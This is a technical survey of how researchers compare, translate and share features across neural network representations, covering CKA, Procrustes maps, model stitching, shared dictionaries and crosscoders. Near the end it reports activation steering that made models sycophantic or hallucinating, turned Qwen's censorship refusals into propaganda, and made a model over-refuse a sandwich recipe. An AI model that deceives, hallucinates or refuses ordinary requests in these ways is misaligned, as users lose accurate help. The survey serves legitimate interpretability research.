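When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". The evidence for it is still thin, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contributed only three sizes each.

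The two teams also got different results when they calibrated CKA to correct for its average chance level. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, calibration removed the trend, reducing it from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas in Shi and colleagues' tests it changed the trend by at most 0.06. One possible reason is that the first result comes from comparing models of different families by capability, and the second from comparing models within a family by size.

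A seemingly minor choice in preparing the states can matter even more. Most of these studies follow Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme values in each state before scaling it to a standard length. When Shi and colleagues omitted the clipping for the BLOOMZ models, the trend at middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models often have a few coordinates with extreme values. These can dominate the distances. The neighbourhood trend remains after calibration, but at least in this family it reverses without clipping.

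### What a disagreement over distances means

The distances between internal states can differ between two models even when the states contain the same information, because a linear layer that reads the states can compensate for any stretching. Training may not favor one set of distances over another.

Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights and training samples. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size met the study's standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, although the networks solved the task equally well. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. The results were less extreme for more realistic image classifiers. With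 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

Different training objectives can also lead to different distances between states. In an idealised model, Shi and colleagues prove that two common objectives produce states whose distances rank in the same order but are related nonlinearly. RSA on those distances would give a perfect score, but CKA would not.

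Vision and language models also differ in how they order the inputs, so a difference in scale alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Shi and colleagues found that, after a simple rescaling, a more flexible one explained about 0.1% or less of the remaining difference in a typical pair.

### How the result depends on the inputs

All these scores measure agreement on a particular set of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by enlarging the pool of possible neighbours for a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA-3B). The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when the pool held 1,024 captioned images, and 0.8% when it held 15 million.

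In a small set, both models may pick the same photo of a car because it is the only car there. In a large set, they can make different but equally reasonable choices: the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

The ten nearest of 15 million inputs are also much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so part of the decline comes from a stricter test. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the set instead, the score stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. If so, the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is rather coarse, since ten inputs out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set.

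Longer captions improved agreement on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words and did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested whether more recent language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. Alignment levelled off when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used the original measures, which are closer to plain text prediction.

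Models that process the same kind of data agree much more than vision and language models do. In the large sets where vision and language models shared almost no neighbours, pairs such as OpenLLaMA-3B and 13B still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The distances between captions of the same kind of object had almost the same order in six language models, even across families, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. When Shi and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384, each doubling reduced the typical nearest-neighbour score by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds.

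These comparisons within one kind of data are more relevant to a shared index of language models than the disputed comparisons between vision and language, and their results are encouraging. But they provide little evidence about agreement across architectures. Both models in each of the 204 pairs behind the calibration debate are transformers.

Researchers can also choose inputs that make the same models look more or less alike. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree on each image, and uses this measure to select images that raise or lower the alignment between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues found that adding more captions for each image also lowers the standard nearest-neighbour score, because the closest caption is then often another description of the same image. A score is therefore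 hard to interpret without knowing which inputs produced it.

### What the scores can do for circuits

A high similarity score, well above its chance baseline, is evidence that two layers hold similar information about the test inputs. Such scores can help researchers decide which layers to compare, especially in models of different depths, but they don't show that the layers share any particular feature.

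Suppose one model's state is (10a, b) and another's is (10a, c), where a, b and c are unrelated properties of the input that vary by the same amount. With enough inputs, their CKA is about 0.9999, because the large first number dominates the inner products. Yet a circuit in the first model could depend entirely on b, which the second model doesn't represent. Similarly, in Koepke and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models on ImageNet, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA.

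A low score can be equally misleading. If one model's state is (10a, b) and the other's is (a, 10b), the two states contain the same information, because rescaling the two numbers turns one state into the other. Yet their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

The inputs also have to exercise the circuit. A set of Wikipedia captions contains few sentences like the John-and-Mary prompt, so two models could agree closely on the captions whether or not they both track which name is repeated. Using only John-and-Mary prompts would make the test more relevant, but even a perfect score would not identify the direction that represents the repeated name, the heads that write it or the connections that use it. Each score also reduces thousands of states to a single number, which is too little information to recover a translation between the models.

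## Can one model's states be translated into another's?

Researchers need an explicit map to carry something specific from one model to another, such as the direction for "the text is in French". The map is a rule that turns any state of the first model into the corresponding state of the second. Researchers fit it by running both models on the same inputs and finding the rule whose outputs are closest to the second model's actual states. Most allow only rotations or other linear maps, because a flexible enough map could itself carry out a model's computation.

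### How researchers fit a map

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation or reflection. Let each row of A be the first model's state for one token and the same row of B the second model's state for that token, after subtracting each model's average state. The method looks for

R that minimises ‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

Rotating A doesn't change the lengths of its rows, so the best R is the one that gives AR and B the largest total inner product. It comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

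AᵀB = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch Σ. Suppose the first model's states for four inputs are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second model's are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). AᵀB then has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Removing the stretches of 8 and 2 leaves R with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise and takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3).

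A rotation requires states of equal length. If the lengths differ, researchers can pad the shorter states with zeros or reduce both models' states to the same number of main directions of variation. Alternatively, they can fit an affine map, also called a stitch:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

The matrix P can be rectangular, and it can stretch some directions and discard others. Because P is so flexible, fitting it takes more data. If each model's state has 2,048 numbers, P has about 4.2 million entries to estimate.

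An earlier approach avoids fitting a map altogether. Researchers pick a set of inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …]

Here x and the aᵢ are one model's states for the input and the anchors. Rotation doesn't change angles, so two models that differ only by a rotation give identical lists. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes these "relative representations" alongside direct translation between two models. Each coordinate has a fixed meaning, such as "similarity to this sentence about cats", but it compares whole inputs and doesn't isolate a single property. The coordinates also match across models only to the extent that the angles between states are the same in each model.

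Generalised Procrustes analysis aligns the states of several models at once. It starts from a consensus G, such as the average of all the models' states, and rotates each model's states as close to G as possible. It then replaces G with the average of the rotated states and repeats both steps until G stops changing. Each model ends up with one rotation into the consensus space, and no model serves as the reference.

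Researchers also have to decide which layers to pair. For copies of one architecture, they can pair layers with the same number. For models of different depths, some pair layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway layer of each model. Others pair the layers that score as most similar. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA, a score of how well linear combinations of two layers' activations correlate. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, whereas relative depth would have paired it with layer 12.

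### Rotating between seeds

Models that differ only in seed should be the easiest to translate. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared nine such copies of Pythia-70M, whose states have 512 numbers. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the others, measuring

explained variance = 1 − (squared rebuilding error / variance of the states)

A perfect autoencoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average state scores 0. Without translation, the average score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and was negative in all the deeper ones. A Procrustes rotation fitted on a single batch of text raised the average score to between 0.85 and 0.99.

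The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. They were also no closer to a simple reordering of the coordinates than a random rotation would be, so any special axes the models have don't line up across seeds. But Procrustes would also give a random-looking rotation for two unrelated sets of states, so the randomness is no evidence that the models' features match.

The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence than they appear. McCann also ran the experiment on a small transformer trained to match brackets, and tested the autoencoder on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the rotated states of other seeds scored 0.98 to 0.99. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's 2026 post about the work, uses the noise score to show how badly untranslated states do. But this noise has no features to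 match, so its score also shows that a high score doesn't require matching features. The autoencoder can apparently rebuild almost anything that varies by the right amount in the right directions. The recovery on Pythia may therefore show little more than that the rotation aligned the main directions of variation. McCann gives no noise score for Pythia.

McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared the entries in their dictionaries before any rotation. On average, an entry's closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. This should not happen if the two models' states differ by a random rotation, because the closest of 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically has a cosine below 0.2.

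McCann concludes that the directions used to rebuild states match across seeds, while the encoders, which detect the features, use rotated axes. This is hard to accept because each autoencoder must rebuild its own model's states from those directions, and the states are also rotated between seeds.

The high cosines more likely arose because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and changed little during training. McCann trained and evaluated them on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which is only 16 tokens per dictionary entry. Chen and colleagues used up to 4 billion tokens. McCann doesn't report whether the autoencoders shared a starting point. Retraining them from different starting points would show whether the high cosines depend on a shared one.

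A more direct test of whether features match is to check whether a dictionary entry is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation helps, but many entries still activate quite differently in the other model.

The bracket-matching models also give some evidence about circuits. McCann aligned the weights of each seed with those of the first as closely as a search could, then removed each of ten components in turn. The effects of these removals correlated between seeds at only 0.52 to 0.69. Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, but the models' parts clearly corresponded less well than the reconstruction scores suggest.

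A single model may need more than one map as it trains. McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy of Pythia and applied it to the same copy at another point in training. Explained variance was 0.91 on the states the autoencoder was trained on. On the states from the other point, it was −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. This result covers one layer of one model, so it only suggests that researchers would have to refit an index during training.

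McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to a model's states to change its behaviour. McCann predicts that this will work, but lists the prediction in the post as untested. Chen and colleagues had already tried something similar with affine maps.

### Stitching models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They trained a map up to the larger model and a map down to the smaller one together, minimising

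error of up(h_A) + error of down(h_B) + error of down(up(h_A)) + error of up(down(h_B))

Each error is the average squared distance from the correct state. The last two terms reward maps that undo each other.

To test the maps, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the resulting state and used the other model's later layers to complete the prediction. They also transferred autoencoders between models. To use the smaller model's autoencoder on the larger model, they translate the larger model's state into the smaller model's space, reconstruct it with the autoencoder and translate the result back. Since the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new autoencoder for the larger model, in which every feature direction d becomes dP, where P is the matrix of the map from the smaller model to the larger one.

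| Models | Prediction loss, smaller | Prediction loss, larger | Prediction loss, stitched smaller to larger | Unexplained variance, original autoencoder | Unexplained variance, transferred autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

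Lower numbers are better throughout. In the GPT-2 pair, the stitched model predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small, so the later layers of GPT-2 medium can evidently use translated states. Stitching hurt prediction more in the other two pairs. The transferred autoencoders failed to reconstruct about 40% to 50% of the variation in the larger model's states, partly because the translated dictionary covers only as many dimensions as the smaller model has (512 of 768 for the Pythia pair).

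The transferred dictionary was still a good starting point for training. An autoencoder for Pythia-160M that started from it reached a high level of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch. Probes transferred better than the dictionary did. A probe trained on the full states of Pythia-70M was about as accurate on translated states from Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model's states.

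The steering results are the clearest evidence that only some directions translate. Chen and colleagues took the average difference between a model's states for English text and for text in another language, then used this direction to steer the model toward answering English prompts in that language. The table gives the share of 163 answers from Gemma-2 9B that were in the target language.

| Language | Vector from the 9B model itself | Vector translated from the 2B model |
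|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The odd French result suggests that the 9B model's own French vector was poor. Otherwise, the translated vectors worked best for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps. This is expected when minimising average squared error, because a direction that rarely varies in the training text adds little to the total error. The maps also did worse at transferring vectors for following instructions, possibly because the web text lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

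Chen and colleagues then compared how well structural and semantic features transferred between the two GPT-2 models. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which would have no counterpart in a smaller model.

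All three pairs share a family, a tokenizer and training data, so these experiments don't test translation between models from different developers.

### Consensus spaces for many models

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026) maps the states of five language models from different developers into one consensus space. Four were transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B), and the fifth was the state space model Mamba-1.4B. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short inputs, averaged each model's states over each input's tokens, and reduced them to 100 dimensions before rotating them. Averaging gives one state per input even when the models tokenize text differently, but it loses information about which token held what.

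They tested the space on inputs they had left out of the fit. Given one model's state for an input, they checked whether the closest of 32 states from another model belonged to the same input. At the final layer, it did 91% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, compared with 3% by chance. Separate linear maps for each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. The weakest pair, Qwen and Mamba, matched nearly 80% of the time.

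A linear map seems able to correct some of the differences between Mamba's states and the transformers'. Pairs that included Mamba had the least similar nearest neighbours, but the best pairwise map, at 97%, was between Mamba and SmolLM2.

Results were much worse in the middle layers, where much of the computation in circuits happens. The consensus space found the right input only 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for the pairwise linear maps, so rotations alone were not enough to relate these layers. One possible reason is that two directions account for at least 98% of the variation in the middle layers of the four transformers. A Procrustes fit depends mostly on those two directions and can't rescale the rest.

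Gabriel and colleagues also found that several promising results were artefacts. The models seemed to agree strongly on which categories of text were similar, with a correlation of 0.91, but much of this agreement came from code and foreign-language text, which every model places far from everything else. Without those categories, the correlation fell to 0.81, and random groupings of the inputs averaged 0.63. Retrieval reached 99% at the first layer, but only because the models receive the same words.

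A space fitted to prose matched 90% of examples from unfamiliar kinds of ordinary English, such as commands and lists, in groups of ten. For mathematical expressions, accuracy was 30%, against 10% by chance. Including code and foreign-language text in the fit raised accuracy on those categories from 45% to 84% and lowered it on the others by only two percentage points.

Finally, they tried using the space to choose which model should answer a question. A question's position seemed to predict whether Pythia would get it right because Pythia failed every arithmetic question and got most factual ones right. Among factual questions alone, they found no such signal. Choosing a model for each question never did better than always using the best one. This is weak evidence about the quality of the map, because Qwen came within two percentage points of the best score on all four kinds of task, so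 there was almost nothing to gain by choosing.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, ran a larger test, using the same kind of repeated rotation on 21 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. They padded shorter states with zeros and fitted the rotations on 45,000 images. For 5,000 new images, a state from one model was closest to another model's state for the same image 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance.

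The individual axes of this space matched less well. Averaged over all axes, the correlation between two models' values on the same axis was between 0.35 and 0.53. This average may understate the agreement, because it gives axes that barely vary the same weight as the important ones. Retrieval can succeed even when individual axes match poorly, because it combines weak evidence from many of them. High retrieval accuracy therefore doesn't establish that individual entries match, which an index would need. Among five ResNets, all from one model family, the correlations were higher, at around 0.7, and retrieval was almost perfect.

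The same method also mapped vision models and language models into a shared space. After fitting on 800 captioned images, matching in this space found the right image for a caption out of 200 images in 54% of cases, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs from the start. CLIP was much better at finding the right caption for an image, at 58% to 41.5%. Fitted rotations can thus reveal more agreement between images and text than the low nearest-neighbour scores suggest, at least within a small set.

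Saha and colleagues also scored how closely the models agreed on each image. When they left a whole category, such as birds, out of the fit, its images got scores largely unrelated to the ones they got when the category was included. Together with the results for mathematical notation and rare languages, this suggests that a map is reliable only for the kinds of input used to fit it.

### Translating without paired examples

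All these methods need both models' states for the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that does not. It translates text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text and are mainly used for search. It learns from a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text in common.

Small networks translate each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translation networks learn to produce embeddings that resemble real ones. Further penalties apply when an embedding translated there and back doesn't return to its starting point, or when translation changes the inner products between embeddings.

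Three of the models were so alike that their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. For the remaining pairs, untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, while vec2vec picked the right text out of 8,192 between 82% and 100% of the time. The results were much worse on medical records, which differ from the questions and encyclopedia passages in the training data. When translating from GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. The average cosine similarity between the translated vectors and their targets barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, but this was no longer close enough to tell similar records apart. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

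Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, matched or exceeded these results with a simple translation, a nearly orthogonal linear map, using 60,000 texts instead of 2 million. Dar groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then pairs clusters across models by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own model. Dar uses these pairs to roughly match individual embeddings and fits a first rotation to the matches with Procrustes, then repeatedly finds better matches and refits.

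Embeddings are easier to translate than the states inside a language model. Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so training directly shapes the distances that a rotation preserves. Training a language model doesn't directly shape the distances in its middle layers. Each text also has only one embedding, so there are no layers or tokens to pair. Gabriel and colleagues found a gap between final and middle layers, which suggests that success with vec2vec is a poor guide to translating the states that circuits use.

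### What a map carries across

With a good map, a researcher who has found the direction d for a feature in one model can calculate dR or dP and use the result in the other model, as Chen and colleagues did for German. This works less reliably for features that are rare or contribute little to the states. If a circuit's intermediate results account for 1% of the variance in a model's states, a map could lose them completely and still explain the other 99%. Researchers who want to translate a circuit therefore have to test the map on the circuit's own features.

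The axes of a consensus space are as arbitrary as those of Grant's common space, because rotating all the models' states together leaves the fit unchanged. To turn the space into an index, researchers would have to find meaningful directions in it separately, for example by training a dictionary.

A map also doesn't show how the models compute and use the directions it matches. Chen and colleagues translated a feature from GPT-2 small that makes an attention head focus on the first token, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, the translated feature had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on attention elsewhere in the model, which they couldn't explain.

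## Can one dictionary of features serve several models?

Researchers can label each entry in a dictionary with the feature it represents, whereas a translation map converts states without identifying the features in them. A dictionary that worked for several models would therefore be the closest thing yet to a shared index. Researchers can train a separate dictionary on each model and then match the entries, or train a single dictionary on all the models at once.

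### Matching separate dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched entries by when they are active. They ran two models on the same text, recorded each entry's strength at every token, and paired each entry with the most correlated entry in the other dictionary. An entry with strengths (0, 4, 0, 2) on four tokens and an entry in the other dictionary with strengths (0, 2, 0, 1) have a correlation of 1, regardless of their directions in the two models. The models must share a tokenizer so that both lists of strengths refer to the same tokens. The model pairs included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and the first 2B version of Gemma with the second.

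This procedure gives every entry a partner, however poor the match, so Lan and colleagues filtered the results. They removed entries that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and kept only pairs whose five most activating tokens had at least one word in common. For their main results, they also excluded cases where several entries had the same partner. They then tested whether the remaining entries are arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the entries for "king" and "queen" have similar directions in one model, their partners should have similar directions in the other.

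Matched pairs scored higher than random pairings on SVCCA at almost every combination of layers after the first. They often scored higher on RSA too, but the RSA scores were much lower, so the distances between features agreed only loosely.

The matching does better than random pairings, so it finds some real similarities between the models. That result doesn't show how many features have counterparts, especially since the filters remove many bad matches before scoring. The Pythia comparison also used only 30,000 tokens for dictionaries of 32,768 entries. Lan and colleagues report that using other amounts of text didn't change the results drastically, but a feature that never appears in the sample can't be matched.

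Dictionaries seem to remove some of the differences between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares models by each input's ten nearest neighbours, first using the raw states and then using the feature strengths from separately trained dictionaries. Agreement was usually higher with the feature strengths, especially between models that process different kinds of data. But this test compares whole inputs, so it doesn't show which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which in another.

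### Training one dictionary on several models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid matching by giving all the models the same numbered list of entries. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its states into strengths, and its own decoder, which holds its direction for every entry. At each training step, they pick one model i at random, encode its state xᵢ, and use the resulting strengths f to rebuild the states of every model:

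f = encoderᵢ(xᵢ)

loss = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − f Dⱼ‖

Dⱼ contains model j's direction for each dictionary entry. Suppose entry 7 has the direction (1, 0) in one model and (0, 2, 0) in another. If the first model's encoder gives entry 7 a strength of 3, the entry adds (3, 0) to the first model's rebuilt state and (0, 6, 0) to the second's. This reduces the loss only if both models' real states vary in these directions on the same inputs, so training pushes entry 7 towards the same meaning in both models.

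Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on the final layers of three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Activation strengths computed from any one model explained part of the variance in the states of the other two. To see which entries the models had in common, the researchers counted how often each entry was active in each model and calculated the entropy of the three models' shares, scaled so that equal use gives 1. More than 1,000 entries formed a peak near 1. A second group was around 0.6, close to the log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 for an entry that two models use equally and the third never uses.

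An entry used equally often by two models could still mean different things in them, such as dogs in one and cars in the other. A stricter measure is the proportion of an entry's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both of the others. This was 50% to 80% for roughly the 100 most important entries, but overall it was only 27% for DinoV2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Some entries were active only in DinoV2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

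The models in this scheme share each entry's index number and strength but not its direction. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that such a dictionary aligns only the index numbers, leaving each model with its own version of every concept. Their alternative uses a fixed random matrix to bring each model's states to the same length, then applies one encoder to all of them. A learned gate divides the entries between a shared dictionary, which has one direction per entry for all models, and a private dictionary for each model. For ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about half the variance in CLIP, which was not used in training.

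A large shared dictionary could reach such scores by holding separate entries for each model. Zhu and Luo therefore add a penalty when models use different entries for the same input. They also tested whether one model's rebuilt state for an image could retrieve another model's state for the same image, and found recall up to 100 times higher than with earlier methods. That comparison is uneven because the earlier methods rebuild each state in its own model's axes, so direct retrieval should fail.

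An index for circuits doesn't need directions that are common to all models. Since each model's axes are partly arbitrary, the index can list a different direction for each model under the same entry, much as a multilingual dictionary lists a different word for each language. The entry only needs to have the same meaning in every model.

### A crosscoder for Llama and Qwen

A crosscoder also has one list of entries and a separate direction for each model, but it computes the strengths from all the models' states together. For models A and B, it minimises

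‖x_A − Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖x_B − Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ‖²

while allowing only a few of the strengths fᵢ to be above zero. Until recently, published work had used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied them to models from different developers, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both are transformers, so despite the title this is a comparison between model families rather than between fundamentally different designs.

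The two models divide text into tokens differently. Llama might read "1989" as one token where Qwen reads "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken align them as follows:

1. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If it matches, pair the two states.
2. If it doesn't, add another token to whichever side has the shorter text, and repeat until the texts match.
3. Pair the states at the last token on each side and discard the others. In the example, the state at "1989" goes with the state at "9".

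If no match is possible, the procedure stops and keeps the pairs it has already found. It aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts in full. Most of the failures were chat transcripts, often with unusual quotation marks, symbols or code. The dictionary also never trains on the discarded states, such as the one at "198". If part of a circuit operates at such a token, the dictionary may miss it.

The crosscoder had 131,072 entries, with about 200 active at a time. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of states from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. It explained 82% of the variance.

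To check that the entries really correspond, they used the crosscoder to carry "persona vectors" from Llama to Qwen. These are directions that make a model behave in an evil or sycophantic way, or make it hallucinate. Jiralerspong and Bricken had found them in Llama without the crosscoder. For a Llama vector v, they took the ten shared entries whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same entries' Qwen directions:

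v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ^Qwen / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the cosine between v and the entry's Llama direction. With only two entries, whose cosines were 0.3 and 0.1, the first would get three quarters of the total weight. The researchers then rescaled the average to the length of the original vector.

The translated vectors had similar effects in Qwen. With the hallucination vector, for example, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. No single entry was close to any of the three vectors (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the crosscoder was combining entries. The similar effects are good evidence that its entries correspond in some useful way across the two models, but this evidence consists of sample answers, not success rates. It also shows little about individual entries, because a mixture can work even if some of its parts are poorly matched. The ten entries behind the hallucination vector included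 ones for formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists.

### The bias towards shared features

Joint training favours features that both models have. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more entry. A concept that both models represent would remove 3 units of error from each, or 6 in total, while a concept that only Llama represents would remove 5. Training favours the shared concept, although the other one would remove more of Llama's error.

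Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with artificial data, so they knew which concepts the two models shared. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and gave about 51 only to model A and about 51 only to model B. They then applied a random affine map to all of model B's directions to imitate a model with different axes. In every type of crosscoder they tried, the concepts that belonged to only one model appeared later in training than the shared ones.

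With real models, researchers usually decide whether an entry is shared by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 4.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.9, which suggests the feature belongs almost entirely to A. A value near 0.5 suggests the feature is shared. The 500 entries most specific to Llama averaged 0.89, so even these had some direction in Qwen.

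A high count of shared entries therefore comes partly from the training objective. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge a similar pressure in their method. They compared the directions in their joint dictionary with those from dictionaries trained on each model alone, counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Only 23% of the joint dictionary's directions had a match in the SigLIP dictionary, 26% in the DinoV2 dictionary and 38% in the ViT dictionary. Joint training may have found real features that the separate dictionaries missed, or it may have merged features that are only roughly alike. Separate dictionaries also vary between training runs, so some mismatch would occur even without this pressure.

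### Features found in only one model

To counteract the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder. It reserves 5% of its entries for Llama and 5% for Qwen, about 6,550 each, and shares the rest. An entry reserved for Llama has no direction in Qwen, and Qwen's error does not affect it. On the artificial data, this version recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. On the real models, it explained as much variance as the standard version.

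One of Qwen's reserved entries controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when Jiralerspong and Bricken added this entry's direction to Qwen's internal states, and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted the direction. Llama has a reserved entry for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts for each entry, steering had a strong effect in the entry's own model and almost none in the other.

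They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned by DeepSeek. They found an entry in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference between the models they had not known about. Strengthening this entry made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

An entry reserved for one model doesn't imply that the other lacks the concept. Llama can discuss Chinese censorship, for example. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direction that is a simple linear counterpart of Qwen's.

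### Shared concepts mistaken for exclusive ones

Most of the reserved entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model flag the ones that might matter for safety. In the categories for violence, hacking and sexual content, it flagged 157 of Qwen's entries and 272 of Llama's. Both models' reserved sections also had entries for medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The two models refuse similar requests, so both probably represent at least some of these concepts.

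The fixed size of the reserved sections is a likely cause. The researchers choose that size before training, and training will use as many reserved entries as it can to reduce the error, even if there are far fewer than 6,550 real differences. Training can easily store a common concept twice, once for each model. The number of exclusive entries therefore depends on the design as much as the number of shared entries in a standard crosscoder does.

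Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to check exclusivity independently. They fitted a separate affine map between the models, used it to translate an entry's direction, and steered each model with its own version. A language model then rated how similar the effects were, with less similar effects giving a higher exclusivity score. The entries for Chinese government positions and American exceptionalism got the highest score, 5, but so did Llama entries for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen entries for leap years and the web framework Django. The other model surely represents these last four topics too.

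High exclusivity scores may reflect a failure of the map. One Llama entry made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The affine maps that Chen and colleagues fitted also failed for languages that were rare in the fitting text, so a feature could score high only because it is too rare for the map to translate. The steering results are better evidence for the ideological features, since they at least show what each one does in its own model.

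Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, conclude that both ways of finding features exclusive to one model wrongly label many shared concepts as exclusive. They avoid the problem by training a sparse network on the difference between two models' MLP layers, so that every feature describes a change. This works only for a model and its fine-tuned version.

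A chance baseline would help when comparing any pair of models. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, notes that training can make a shared feature look specific by suppressing its direction in one condition or by splitting it across several entries. As a control, it trains a "null" crosscoder with the same data and settings. It treats a crosscoder's findings as evidence of real differences only if that crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

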